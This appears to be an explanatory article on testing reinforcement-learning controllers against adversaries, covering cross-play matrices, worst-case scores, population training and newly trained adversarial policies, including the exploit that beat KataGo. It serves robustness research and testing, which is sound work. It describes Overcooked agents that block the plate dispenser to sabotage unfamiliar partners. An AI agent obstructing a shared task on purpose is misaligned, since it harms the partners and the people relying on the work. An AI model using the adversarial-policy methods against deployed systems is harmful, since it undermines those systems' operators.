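# Testing a learned controller against a population of adversaries: cross-play matrices, worst-case scores and signs of convergence

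## What robustness against an adversary means

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program acts, receives a score for the result, and adjusts itself to score higher. Engineers use it to produce controllers for machines such as walking robots, small aircraft and wind farms. Most of these controllers learn in a simulator, and one that performs well there may fail when it meets a gust, a faulty sensor or a deliberate attack. Researchers therefore often train the controller alongside an adversary, a second program that disturbs it to lower its score. To test the outcome, they can save all the controllers and adversaries from training, run every controller against every adversary, and enter the scores in a table called the cross-play matrix. Interpreting this table requires a definition of robustness, and the usual one comes from game theory.

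### Policies, rewards and returns

A policy is a rule that turns what a program observes into what it does next. Here the policy is normally a neural network. For an aircraft, it might take in speed, attitude and distance from the planned path, and output commands for the rudder, ailerons, elevator and throttle. After each step the simulator issues a reward, a number the designer chose to measure success. For the aircraft, the reward rises as the tracking error shrinks. The return is the total reward the controller collects in an episode, which is one run of the task from start to finish. (Many papers discount later rewards, multiplying the reward at step t by γ^t with γ a little below 1. This changes the numbers but not the reasoning below.) Starting positions, noise and the policy itself may all involve chance, so the same controller earns different returns in different episodes. The theory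 therefore uses the expected return, which is the average over many episodes.

Training starts from a network with random weights and alternates between running episodes and adjusting the weights. A training run is one complete training from its own random starting weights, and researchers identify it by its seed, the number that starts the random number generator. Runs that differ only in their seeds can produce very different controllers. Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017) remarked in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* that on hard tasks such as a simulated two-legged walker, only a small fraction of runs produce stable walking. They trained 50 policies for each task they studied.

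### The game between controller and adversary

The controller has policy p, the adversary has policy q, and J(p, q) is the controller's expected return when they play each other. At every step the adversary receives the controller's reward with the sign reversed, so the game is zero-sum. The controller is trained to raise J and the adversary to lower it. The adversary can stand in for the worst combination of weather, wear and modelling error, so no real enemy has to exist. Pinto and colleagues argued, for example, that unexpectedly high friction amounts to an extra force at the points of contact, directed against the motion.

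An adversary can interfere with the controller's actions, its observations, or the dynamics, which are the rules for how the surroundings change from one step to the next.

*Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control* (Tessler, Efroni and Mannor, 2019) studies two adversaries that act on the controller's action a. The first replaces a with its own action with probability α, much like a sudden push. The second blends its action ā into every command, so that the machine executes (1 − α)a + αā, which resembles a constant force such as extra weight. In both cases α limits the adversary's power, and α = 0 gives ordinary reinforcement learning. *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* (Vinitsky, Du and colleagues, 2020) instead adds the two actions together, after clipping the controller's to [−1, 1] and the adversary's to [−0.25, 0.25]. Clipping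 the sum would have let a controller cancel the adversary by keeping its own command at the edge of the range.

An adversary on observations falsifies the controller's readings without directly changing the environment. In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) defined a set B(s) of permitted false readings for each true state s, typically states close to s. The controller acts on the false reading, but the simulator computes the next state from the true one. In *Adversarial Sensor Errors for Safe and Robust Wind Turbine Fleet Control*, for example, Quick, Nilsen and colleagues (2026) let the adversary shift the measured wind speed by up to 4 m/s and the measured wind direction by up to 10 degrees.

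*Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Control of Fixed-Wing Aircraft under Model Uncertainty* (Marquis, Wilhelm and colleagues, 2025) describes an adversary that alters the dynamics of a simulated small uncrewed aircraft by changing its six aerodynamic coefficients. The adversary must stay within two limits taken from flight data, one on the size of each alteration and one on how far it may change between steps 0.04 seconds apart. Without the second limit, the adversary could flip the aerodynamics from one extreme to the other faster than any real aircraft would experience.

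The division into three is for convenience. The survey *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (Schott, Delas and colleagues, 2024) classifies attacks on actions as changes to the dynamics, because an altered command, like an altered coefficient, directly changes the next state and therefore the rest of the episode. A false reading has an effect only if it changes the controller's action.

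A test has to fix an adversary class, the set of all adversaries it permits, by stating what they may disturb and by how much. Pinto and colleagues observed that an unreasonably strong adversary can always prevent the controller from doing its task, in which case every controller looks equally bad. Schott and colleagues describe a related problem in training, where extreme enough disturbances make the policy drift towards choosing every action with equal probability. Any claim of robustness holds only for the adversary class tested. Vinitsky and colleagues note, for instance, that an adversary with a small budget on actions cannot reproduce large changes in a robot's mass or friction.

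### The true worst case

Once the class is fixed, each controller has a true worst case, the lowest expected return that any member of the class can force on it:

V(p) = min over q of J(p, q).

The minimum runs over the entire class, including adversaries that nobody has trained. Tessler and colleagues define the value of a policy this way, and *Efficient Action Robust Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Policy Execution Uncertainty* (2023) extends the definition to an adversary that occasionally takes control. Robust training is then the search for the controller with the highest V(p), written max over p of min over q of J(p, q). The order matters because the controller is chosen first and stays fixed, and the adversary can then adapt to that controller's weaknesses.

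For a given class of adversaries, V(p) depends only on the controller p, while J(p, q) also depends on the adversary q. Since V(p) is the minimum of J(p, q) over the class, J(p, q) ≥ V(p) for every q in the class. A controller's score against one adversary can therefore overstate its robustness by any amount but, apart from sampling error, cannot understate it.

In a small enough problem, one can compute V(p) exactly, as Zhang and colleagues proved for adversaries that alter observations. The method starts with any guess at the value of each state. For each state, it then finds the permitted false reading that leads to the lowest sum of expected immediate reward and discounted value of the next state, and takes that sum as the new guess. Repeating this step brings the guesses to the controller's true worst-case values. But the method has to visit every state and compare every permitted reading,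 and a robot with 17 continuous joint angles and velocities has infinitely many states. For such machines, researchers train adversaries to find damaging ones, but training isn't guaranteed to find the worst.

### Robust adversarial reinforcement learning

The 2017 paper by Pinto and colleagues is the usual starting point for this line of work. Its idea came from H-infinity control, a part of control theory that treats nature as an opponent and designs for the worst disturbance, and Jun Morimoto and Kenji Doya had already brought that idea into reinforcement learning in 2005. Pinto and colleagues added deep neural networks and a simple training loop:

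1. Hold the adversary's policy constant, run episodes, and update the controller to raise its return.
2. Hold the controller's policy constant, run new episodes, and update the adversary to lower that return.
3. Go back to the first step.

They advised against keeping one adversary throughout, because the controller could overfit to it, learning to counter its particular disturbances and little else. In their experiments the adversary pushed on chosen parts of a simulated body, such as the foot of a one-legged hopper or the torso and both feet of a running "half-cheetah". With the adversary removed, the best half-cheetah controller trained against an adversary averaged a return of 5,444, compared with 5,093 for the best one from ordinary training. For the two-legged walker, the figures were 5,854 and 5,418. The hopper and a simulated swimmer did very slightly worse than with ordinary training.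 The new controllers also performed better when the experimenters changed the robots' mass and friction. This is better evidence for the method, because its purpose was to prepare controllers for such mismatches.

Later results are less uniform. Vinitsky and colleagues trained hoppers against a single adversary that could add to every action. Over a range of altered masses and frictions, these hoppers averaged 1,094, while hoppers trained without an adversary averaged 1,182. On a second set of tests, which changed the friction of individual body parts, the hoppers trained against an adversary averaged 913 and the others averaged 472. Vinitsky and colleagues suspect that their results differ from those of 2017 partly because the points of attack in the 2017 experiments were hand-picked.

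The loop is also only a rough approximation of the max-min problem. Solving that problem exactly would require fully retraining the adversary after every change to the controller, whereas the loop gives each side a limited number of updates before switching. Reddi, Tölle and colleagues (2024) point out in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula* that this alternation does not guarantee convergence, and that earlier work had found it unstable even in linear-quadratic control, one of the simplest problems in control theory. *UACER* (2025) describes the same alternation and the same instability. The approach is still common, and in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call it a dominant paradigm.

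Wu and colleagues attribute part of the trouble to overly aggressive adversaries, because these knock a simulated walker into near-fallen states so often that it gets little practice at walking. They therefore reduce the adversary's reward whenever the controller is already in a risky state. Reddi and colleagues start with an adversary that acts at random and make it stronger in stages. Both changes help training, but they also make training scores a less reliable guide to the true worst case. Under Wu and colleagues' scheme, the adversary's reward is no longer the exact negative of the controller's, so even a perfectly trained adversary might not attain V(p).

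### A crosswind game

In a game small enough to solve by hand, a vehicle has to hold its line in a crosswind. The controller picks one correction a between −1 and 1, the adversary picks one wind w from the same range, and neither sees the other's choice beforehand. The controller's score is −(a − w)², which is 0 when the correction matches the wind exactly and falls with the square of the mismatch.

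For a given a, the most harmful wind is the one furthest away. If a is positive that is w = −1, at a distance of 1 + a; if a is negative it is w = 1, at a distance of 1 − a. Either way the distance is 1 + |a|, and the true worst case is

V(a) = −(1 + |a|)².

The worst-case score is highest at a = 0, where it equals −1. The most robust controller therefore makes no correction and has a moderate loss in a strong wind from either side.

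Suppose the wind in training is always w = 1. The best controller for this wind is a = 1, which scores 0 in training, the highest score the game allows. But an adversary can reverse the wind to w = −1 without making it stronger, and the controller's score then falls to its worst case of −(1 + 1)² = −4, the lowest the game allows.

| Correction | w = −1 | w = 0 | w = 1 | Even mixture of −1 and 1 | True worst case |
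|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a = 1 | −4 | −1 | 0 | −2 | −4 |
| a = 0.5 | −2.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −1.25 | −2.25 |
| a = 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| a = −1 | 0 | −1 | −4 | −2 | −4 |

The controller can guarantee itself a score of at least −1 by choosing a = 0. The adversary cannot limit the controller to −1 with a single fixed wind, because for any w it chooses, the controller that sets a = w scores 0. The result therefore depends on who has to commit first. If the controller does, the result is the max over a of the min over w, which is −1. If the adversary does, it is the min over w of the max over a, which is 0.

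A fixed choice of this kind is a pure strategy. A mixed strategy draws the choice at random with set probabilities. Let the adversary play w = 1 half the time and w = −1 the other half. The expected score of a correction a is then

−½(a − 1)² − ½(a + 1)² = −(1 + a²),

which is again highest at a = 0 and again equals −1 there. The mixture holds every controller to −1 or less, and the gap between the two orders of play closes. The controller has no use for a mixture here. If it randomised its correction, its expected score against any wind would be the score of its average correction minus the variance, so the randomness would only cost it.

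In other games the controller has to randomise. Tessler and colleagues give an example in which the controller chooses a, the adversary chooses b, both between −1 and 1, and the score is the square of the executed action (1 − α)a + αb. With α = 0.25, a controller with a fixed action can guarantee only 0.25, because the adversary can push the executed action towards zero. If the controller plays −1 and 1 with equal probability, the adversary cannot tell which direction to push, and the guarantee rises to 0.5625. Zhang and colleagues found something similar for false observations. In their three-state example, the best policy for undisturbed conditions earns no reward once an adversary falsifies its observations, while a policy that ignores observations and acts at random still earns some.

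Several papers on adversarial training, including those by Pinto, Reddi and Wu with their colleagues, write the two orders of play as equal. The crosswind game shows that this equality can depend on mixed strategies, and Vinitsky and colleagues object that a single trained adversary does not provide them. They give the example of a robot that walks east in a wind from the north or the south. Against one fixed wind, it learns to lean and may become unstable when the wind stops. Adding independent noise to each of the adversary's actions, the usual way to introduce randomness, changes little. If the noise is small, the robot can still lean against the average wind, and if it is large, the gusts cancel over time. Neither case resembles a strong wind that lasts the whole episode and could have come from either side. To represent that, the adversary would have to choose a side at random at the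 start and keep to it, which is one argument for training with several adversaries.

Even in the crosswind game, two controllers can have the same training score but differ in robustness. A controller trained in still air, w = 0, settles on a = 0 and scores 0. A controller trained in a steady wind of w = 1 also scores 0, but their worst-case scores are −1 and −4 respectively. A single controller's score also changes with the adversary. The controller a = 0 scores 0 in still air, −1/3 on average when the wind is uniformly random between −1 and 1, and −1 against the even mixture.

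## Building the matrix and swapping adversaries between runs

A cross-play matrix has a row for each controller and a column for each adversary, and the cell in row i and column j holds an estimate of J(pᵢ, qⱼ).

### Filling in the cells

The procedure has five steps:

1. Freeze the policies. Save the weights of every controller and adversary and switch off learning, because a policy that went on learning would be a different policy by the last cell. Freeze any running averages that a network uses to rescale its inputs as well.
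2. Choose the rows and columns. Every adversary must respect the limits of the adversary class. If one of them can push harder than the class allows, a controller's lowest score may fall below its true worst case.
3. Fix the starting conditions. Prepare a list of starting states and random seeds, and use the same list for every pairing.
4. Run one episode per entry in the list for each pairing.
5. Record the mean return and its standard error, which is the standard deviation of the returns divided by the square root of the number of episodes.

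Shared starting conditions make comparisons between cells more precise. Suppose episode returns have a standard deviation of 400 and each cell has 20 episodes. If two cells use separate starting conditions, the difference between their means has a standard error of √(400²/20 + 400²/20), or about 126. With shared conditions, a start that is hard for one controller is usually hard for the other too, so part of the variation cancels in the difference. If the paired returns have a correlation of 0.75, the standard error falls to about 63.

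If the 20 shared starts happen to be easy, every cell comes out too high, so the list has to cover the conditions in which the controller will work. Each cell is also an average over these conditions, which can hide a bad combination. *MAESTRO* (Samvelyan, Khan and colleagues, 2023), a paper on choosing training opponents and playing fields together, gives an example with three opponents and four fields. The table's entries are the learner's regret, meaning how far its score falls short of the best possible one. The opponent with the highest average regret (0.35) and the field with the highest average regret (0.4) give a regret of only 0.4 when combined. The highest regret in the table, 0.6, comes from an opponent and a field whose averages are both lower. A tester who keeps the return of every episode, rather than only the cell means, can look for such cases afterwards.

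A matrix of 10 controllers and 12 adversaries has 120 cells, so at 20 episodes per cell it takes 2,400 episodes. That is little computation compared with training. Vinitsky and colleagues trained their simulated robots for 700 rounds of 100,000 steps, or 70 million steps per run, with episodes of at most 1,000 steps. At that length, 2,400 episodes take at most 2.4 million steps, less than 4% of a single training run. But the number of episodes grows with the product of rows and columns, so doubling both quadruples it.

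### Control rows and columns

Some rows and columns are included only as baselines for interpreting the others. One such column uses no adversary and records ordinary performance. Without it, a reader can't tell whether a controller that scores 1,000 against every adversary is good but under heavy attack, or can't do the task at all.

In a random-noise column, the disturbances have the same size limit as the adversary's but aren't chosen to cause harm. If a trained adversary does no more harm than the noise, it has probably failed to find a weakness. The noise should include a part that stays constant for a whole episode, because disturbances drawn afresh at every step tend to cancel out.

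A control row holds a conventional controller, one that engineers designed without reinforcement learning. It gives every adversary a common opponent and indicates whether the learned controllers are worth having. Quick and colleagues, for example, tested their wind-farm controllers with clean sensors, with random sensor noise and against each adversary. They added a conventional controller as another row and used the same five wind conditions for every pairing.

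Adding one control row and two control columns enlarges the 10-by-12 matrix to 11 by 14, for a total of 154 cells and 3,080 episodes. A smaller example, with made-up returns, has three controllers, each from a separate training run and trained alongside the adversary with the same number.

| | No adversary | Random noise | Adversary 1 | Adversary 2 | Adversary 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controller 1 | 3,400 | 3,300 | 3,000 | 1,200 | 900 |
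| Controller 2 | 3,200 | 3,100 | 1,500 | 2,800 | 1,300 |
| Controller 3 | 3,500 | 3,400 | 900 | 1,400 | 3,200 |
| Conventional controller | 2,400 | 2,300 | 2,000 | 1,900 | 2,100 |

Controller 1 loses 100 points to noise and 400 to its own adversary, but 2,500 to adversary 3. The conventional controller scores lowest in calm conditions, but its score never falls below 1,900. This does not show that it is the most robust of the four, because none of these adversaries trained against it. An adversary that did might find a weakness that the other three missed.

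### Generations, training runs and training methods

Matrices that look alike can contain quite different collections of policies, and the conclusions they support differ accordingly.

A matrix of generations comes from a single training run. Researchers save the controller and the adversary at intervals, then pair every saved controller with every saved adversary to check whether late controllers still cope with early adversaries. The diagonal pairs policies from the same stage of training. Because each policy developed from the one before it, the rows are not independent repetitions, and another seed might have produced a different history.

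A matrix of training runs contains the final policies of several runs that used the same method and differed only in their seeds. The diagonal cells pair each controller with the adversary it trained against, and the other cells pair it with adversaries from other runs. The matrix can show whether a controller has learned to handle the adversary class or only its own training adversary. The test is fair because all the adversaries come from the same training procedure and obey the same limits.

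A matrix that compares controllers from different training methods needs several seeds per method, because with only one run each, a lucky seed could make a method look better than it is. In *MAESTRO*, for example, Samvelyan and colleagues compared their method with six others, which combined two ways of choosing the playing field with three ways of choosing the opponent. They used two competitive games. In Laser Tag, two players move around a grid and try to hit each other with a beam of light, and in the other game, two cars race around a track.

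For every pair of methods, each seed of one method played each seed of the other. Laser Tag had 10 seeds per method, 13 human-designed levels and 5 episodes per level, or 10 × 10 × 13 × 5 = 6,500 episodes per pair. The racing game had 5 seeds per method, 21 Formula 1 tracks and 5 episodes per track, or 5 × 5 × 21 × 5 = 2,625 episodes per pair. The seven methods form 21 pairs, so a full Laser Tag tournament took 136,500 episodes. None of the policies had seen these levels or tracks in training.

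In both games the new method had the highest average return against the other methods. Samvelyan and colleagues gave standard errors over the 10 or 5 seeds, not over the thousands of episodes. This is the right choice for comparing methods, because running more episodes with the same ten policies gives little more information about how an eleventh would perform. The averages still depend on which methods are included, since a policy that exploits one common habit will do well if most of its opponents share it. The researchers also trained specialists on single levels and tracks. On average, the new method's policies beat these specialists too, despite never having trained on those levels and tracks.

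### One adversary or three

The best-known matrix of training runs in robust control comes from Vinitsky and colleagues, who tested in 2020 whether controllers overfit to a single adversary. They trained some controllers against one adversary and others against a population of three. In the population runs, the program picks one adversary at random at the start of each episode, and each adversary learns only from the episodes in which it plays. The adversaries start from different random weights, and nothing else in the method makes them differ. The idea is that a controller that adapts too closely to one adversary becomes easier for another to exploit.

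After training, the researchers swapped adversaries between seeds and ran 20 trials per cell. For the controllers trained against one adversary, the diagonal scores were high and the off-diagonal scores were very poor. The diagonal scores are roughly what a researcher would usually report at the end of training, and they would not have revealed the problem. The controller's own adversary could have done anything that the adversaries from other seeds could do, so each low score was a fair upper limit on the controller's true worst case.

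The controllers trained against three adversaries did about equally well on and off the diagonal. Each cell in their matrix averages the scores against the three adversaries from one seed, which partly hides differences between those adversaries. If a controller scores 3,000 against two of them and 500 against the third, the cell shows 2,167.

Vinitsky and colleagues themselves raised a more serious objection, that the three adversaries might "simply" be weaker. There is some reason to suspect this, because they held the total number of simulated steps constant, which gave each of the three only about a third of the practice that a single adversary had. If all the adversaries were weak, a controller would easily handle even those it had not trained against.

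Their reply relies on tests without an adversary, in which they changed the robots' bodies and surroundings and compared average returns over ten seeds. The first set of tests multiplied torso mass and overall friction by factors from 0.7 to 1.3 for the hopper. For the half-cheetah and the four-legged ant, the factors ran from 0.5 to 1.5 for mass and from 0.1 to 0.9 for friction. The second set used eight combinations of high and low friction on different parts of the body and, in some cases, the floor. The comparison also included domain randomisation, which trains the controller under randomly chosen physical conditions, here drawn from the same ranges as the first set of tests.

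| Robot and test | No adversary | One adversary | Three adversaries | Five adversaries | Domain randomisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, mass and overall friction | 1,182 | 1,094 | 2,039 | 2,021 | 2,662 |
| Hopper, friction by part | 472 | 913 | 1,598 | 1,565 | 1,636 |
| Half-cheetah, mass and overall friction | 5,659 | 5,593 | 5,912 | 6,323 | 3,864 |
| Half-cheetah, friction by part | 5,592 | 5,664 | 6,046 | 6,406 | 3,656 |
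| Ant, mass and overall friction | 6,336 | 6,349 | 6,432 | 6,438 | 6,743 |
| Ant, friction by part | 2,908 | 3,206 | 3,272 | 3,203 | 3,613 |

Vinitsky and colleagues argued that the controllers would not have improved on these tasks if the three adversaries had merely been weak. The friction-by-part tests are the better evidence, because the researchers had used the other set of tests to choose their training settings.

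The reply is more convincing for some robots than for others. Training the hopper against three adversaries instead of one raised its average score on the friction-by-part tests by 75%. Nearly all of this gain came from five of the eight tests, where scores rose from around 1,150 to well over 2,000. On the other three, controllers trained against three adversaries scored about 600, hardly more than the roughly 550 scored by controllers trained without any. The half-cheetah improved by 7% with three adversaries and 13% with five. The ant improved by only 2% with three adversaries instead of one, and not at all with five.

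The tests also measure something different from the swaps because, as the researchers acknowledged, most of these changes in mass and friction probably lie outside the adversary class. Better scores on these tests make it less likely that the controllers had learned nothing from weak opponents, but they do not show how the controllers would do against a strong adversary within the class. Playing both groups of controllers against one common set of adversaries would have been more direct.

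More adversaries did not always help. On the hopper's friction-by-part tests, which tried up to eleven adversaries, the average rose up to three and then generally declined. The researchers suspected that the training data were spread too thinly, but did not test this separately. They also left open why populations help at all. Several adversaries might approximate a mixed strategy, or having more of them might just improve the odds that one is strong.

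### Larger populations and newly trained opponents

Czempin and Gleave (2022) returned to the idea in *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*. They pointed out that the 2020 swaps used adversaries from other training runs, whereas an attacker could train a new one against the finished controller. They therefore froze each controller, trained new adversaries against it, and measured how much training the adversaries needed to beat it.

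They also gave every opponent as many training steps as the main policy, so that a larger population no longer meant less training for each member. Training a policy with n opponents therefore takes n + 1 times as much computation as training a single policy. Their baseline was self-play, in which a policy trains against itself or, if the two sides have different roles, against a partner that learns alongside it. For each setting, they trained five policies and attacked each with three new adversaries, making 15 attacks. The policies under attack had trained for 25 million steps, and the adversaries trained for up to 50 million.

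One of the two games was a zero-sum version of Laser Tag, in which the player who is hit loses a point. Against self-play policies, the new adversaries were ahead on average after fewer than 15 million steps, less than 60% of the steps used to train those policies. Adversaries needed longer against policies trained with populations of 20 to 80 opponents. With 80 opponents, an adversary needed almost twice as many steps as against self-play, but the policy took 81 times as much training as a single one. The relative gains shrank as the population grew.

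The advantage did not last under longer attacks. Adversaries that kept training eventually beat the population-trained policies on average, while those attacking self-play policies got worse after about 20 million steps. By then, self-play looked more robust. Czempin and Gleave suggested that training an adversary against self-play policies may be less stable. If so, self-play looked more robust partly because the attack failed. Self-play policies also varied widely, and some were hard to exploit even without special training.

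In the other game, Simple Push, a defender knows which of two landmarks is the real target, and an aggressor has to work it out by watching the defender. Attacks on this game succeeded only after the researchers added a channel through which the players could send each other one of 50 meaningless signals, which an ideal player would ignore. A new adversary in the defender's role then earned almost twice the defender's usual return against an aggressor trained by self-play.

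Training the aggressor against a population largely removed the problem. After an adversary had trained against it for 25 million steps, the aggressor still did about as well as a self-play aggressor did against its ordinary partner. Adversaries that trained for longer got ahead, but only slightly. Training against two opponents worked as well as training against 4, 8 or 16. Czempin and Gleave attribute this to the game having few broad strategies, and suggest that adversaries that can only disturb a robot's movements may also have few. That would be another reason small populations sufficed in 2020.

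### Joint policy correlation

The contrast between the diagonal and the other cells can be put into a number. In *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) introduced joint policy correlation for policies that learn side by side. They repeated the same training with different seeds, paired every first player with every second player, and ran 100 episodes per cell. With D̄ for the mean of the diagonal and Ō for the mean of all the other cells, the proportional loss is

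R = (D̄ − Ō) / D̄.

In the made-up matrix above, leaving out the control row and columns, the diagonal cells are 3,000, 2,800 and 3,200, so D̄ = 3,000. The other six cells are 1,200, 900, 1,500, 1,300, 900 and 1,400, so Ō = 1,200. This gives R = (3,000 − 1,200) / 3,000 = 0.6. The average return is 60% lower when controllers face adversaries from other runs.

Lanctot and colleagues measured the loss in a version of Laser Tag in which a successful tag earns a point and the tagged player loses nothing. On the smallest map, the diagonal mean was 30.44 and the mean of the other cells was 20.03, a loss of 34.2%. On two larger maps, the losses were 62.5% and 71.7%. But the loss was only 0.3% in a game of collecting apples and 2.2% in one where both players had to reach their destinations. The researchers presume that these games need little coordination, so it hardly matters which partner a player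 trained with.

Their remedy was to train each policy against a mixture of others instead of one current partner. On the largest Laser Tag map, this cut the loss to 15%. The off-diagonal mean rose from 5.71 to 15.90, but the diagonal mean fell slightly, from 20.15 to 18.72, so comparing only scores with training partners would have ranked the better method second.

The measure needs some care in an adversarial test because Lanctot and colleagues added the two players' rewards in each cell, and in a zero-sum game every sum would be 0. Their general version keeps a separate table for each player, and the table of the controller's returns is the relevant one for robustness.

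When one side is an adversary, a positive R also proves that at least one controller's training partner fell short of the worst case. If every adversary had found the most damaging policy against its own controller, each diagonal cell would be the lowest in its row and R could not be above zero, apart from sampling error. In the made-up matrix, controller 1 scores 2,100 points lower against adversary 3 than against adversary 1, its training partner. An R of zero proves much less, because a matrix in which every cell is 500 has R = 0, and its controllers may all be equally bad.

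R is a ratio, so it depends on where the reward scale has its zero. Adding 1,000 points to every return in the made-up matrix changes no policy or ranking, but lowers R from 0.6 to 0.45. R can also be undefined. Suppose that in the crosswind game one controller trains in a steady wind of 1 and another in a steady wind of −1. Each scores 0 in its own wind and −4 in the other's, so D̄ = 0 and R is undefined. The plain difference D̄ − Ō, here 4 points, avoids this problem and is safer to use whenever returns can be zero or negative.

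### Sabotage in cooperative games

Researchers also use cross-play matrices for cooperative tasks, where both players share one reward. A low score in these tasks may instead come from two policies having learned incompatible habits, as when each waits for the other to move first, or from one policy obstructing its partner on purpose. Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*.

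One of their test games was Overcooked, in which two cooks prepare and serve dishes together. They examined a training method called adversarial diversity, which tries to discover different ways of playing by rewarding policies for scoring well with their own partner and badly with others. In a small kitchen, its policies scored 240 with their own partners and 1.25 with unfamiliar ones. The low score came from sabotage rather than a clash of strategies. When the cooks recognised an unfamiliar partner, they stood in front of the plate dispenser so that no dish could be finished.

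The proposed remedy allows only policies that are a best response to at least one possible partner. This excludes blocking the plates, which is never a best response to anyone. Under this rule, the same method scored 240 both with its own partners and with strangers, which suggests that the small kitchen allows few strategies that really conflict.

Low scores can still occur under the rule. In the same kitchen, the researchers trained an adversary against a fixed policy that scored 240 in self-play, and the pair scored 4.6. The fixed policy assumed that the two cooks would walk around each other clockwise, but the adversary went anticlockwise. Going anticlockwise is a sensible way to play, so the low score exposed a real weakness in the fixed policy. The scores of 1.25 and 4.6 are almost the same, so one has to watch the episodes to tell the two cases apart.

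The rule has no effect in a zero-sum test, because the adversary's most damaging policy is always a best response to the controller. Low scores in a controller-against-adversary matrix therefore don't need this check.

Another result from these experiments does apply to adversaries. Lauffer and colleagues combined seeds and methods in one 30-by-30 grid, with 1,000 episodes per cell. It included two groups of self-play policies that differed only in how strongly training encouraged random exploration. In one kitchen, policies within a group tended to settle on the same strategy and worked well together, but the two groups were completely incompatible. A matrix of seeds from just one group would have had high scores on and off the diagonal. Similarly, if every run of a method produces adversaries that push a hopper forwards, swapping them between runs cannot reveal that the hopper falls over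 when pushed backwards.

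## Training new adversaries against a finished controller

A cross-play matrix contains only a few members of the adversary class, so the lowest score in a controller's row (the row minimum) is only an upper bound on the controller's true worst-case score. Adding a column either lowers the row minimum or leaves it unchanged.

The bound can be far too high because most of the adversaries in a row trained against other controllers. In the made-up matrix above, controller 1's lowest score is 900, against adversary 3, which learned to disturb controller 3. Adversary 1 trained against controller 1, but only while that controller was still changing. None of the three adversaries trained against the finished controller 1, so the direct remedy is to train one that does.

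### How to train one

Freezing the controller turns the two-player game into an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, as Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, set out formally. The next state still depends on what both sides do, but the controller now follows a fixed rule. From the adversary's side, it is part of the environment, like friction or gravity. The procedure is as follows:

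1. Freeze the controller and build it into the simulator. At each step the simulator takes the adversary's disturbance, computes the controller's response and returns the next state.
2. Give the adversary the controller's reward with the sign reversed, and hold it to the limits of the adversary class.
3. Train the adversary from random weights with a standard algorithm until it stops improving.
4. Repeat with other seeds, other training settings and, if possible, other kinds of attack.
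5. Run every resulting adversary against the controller and keep the strongest. Measure its score again on fresh episodes, because the lowest of many noisy scores tends to be too low.

Game theorists call the policy that does best against a fixed opponent a best response, so an adversary trained this way is an approximate best response.

The crosswind game shows why the fourth step matters. Suppose the controller is frozen at a = 0.5, so the adversary's reward is (0.5 − w)², and the adversary learns by changing w in small steps. If w starts below 0.5, it moves down to −1, and the controller scores −2.25, its true worst case. If w starts above 0.5, it moves up to 1 and stays there, because any small change away from 1 reduces the adversary's reward. The controller then scores −0.25 and looks far more robust than it is. With starting winds drawn evenly from −1 to 1, one run in four ends at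 w = 1. The chance that five independent runs all end there is (1/4)⁵, or about 0.1%.

### Robot contests and card games

Gleave and colleagues applied the procedure to policies that other researchers had trained for contests between simulated robots. Those policies had trained for 680 to 1,360 million steps against earlier versions of their opponents. Gleave and colleagues trained the new adversaries for 20 million steps, less than 3% as many, and kept the best of five seeds for each victim policy.

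In one contest, a runner has to get past a blocker. The ordinary blocker won 47% of episodes, and the new adversary won 86% while lying contorted on the ground. The runner fell over without any contact. When its readings of the blocker's position were replaced with a constant, the runner won 99% of episodes against the adversary but lost 78% against the ordinary blocker. The adversary's success therefore depended on what the runner observed. Unfamiliar behaviour alone did not explain it, since opponents that moved at random or not at all won less than 1% of episodes.

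The researchers then retrained the runner against the adversary, whose win rate fell from almost 90% to about 10%. In a matrix with that adversary as a column, this would have looked like a large gain in robustness. But a new adversary, trained against the retrained runner, won at least as often as the first one originally had, by tripping the runner up.

A newly trained adversary can be weaker than an existing opponent. In sumo wrestling between humanoid robots, the adversaries trained against two of the three victims won 62% and 45% of episodes, in both cases less than the best existing opponent. The matrix should therefore keep the columns for existing opponents and add new ones for the trained adversaries.

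Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) turned this procedure into a measure for board and card games in *Approximate Exploitability*. A policy's exploitability is how far its score against a best response falls short of what perfect play would guarantee. Calculating this exactly requires going through every line of play, so they instead trained an approximate best response, using a neural network and a search that looks ahead with the actual policy being tested.

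The researchers used small games to check the result against the exact answer. Against a random player in Leduc poker, a miniature form of poker, a response learned with a neural network found 86% of the true exploitability. A version that stored a separate value for each situation found 99.6%. The exact calculation is clearly preferable in these games, since in Leduc poker it took 30 microseconds, compared with 150 seconds for the learned response.

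In a much larger poker game, Timbers and colleagues also tried local best response, an older method that combines a short search with a hand-written poker rule. They chose simple opponents whose exploitability they could work out by hand.

| Opponent | Share found by the learned response | Share found by local best response |
|---|---|---|
| Always folds | 100% | 99.7% |
| Always calls | 69% | 99.1% |
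| Plays at random | 98.9% | 64.6% |

For each method, there was one opponent where it missed about a third of the exploitability and the other method found nearly all of it. The hand-written rule succeeded against an opponent that always calls because it assumes its opponent will do so.

A generally strong opponent is no substitute for a best response. Timbers and colleagues had a nearly unbeatable Leduc poker program play a weak learned player, and the program won only 30% of what a best response could have won. In rock-paper-scissors, choosing at random is unbeatable in the long run, but it only breaks even against a player who always picks rock.

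### Defended Go programs

Some of the most thorough tests of this kind come from the board game Go. KataGo, an open-source program, plays far better than any human. It combines a neural network with search, and its strength depends on the number of positions it examines (called visits) before each move.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an adversary that won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. Training the adversary took 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. It won by luring KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. When the researchers barred KataGo from passing in such positions, the same adversary lost all 1,000 games.

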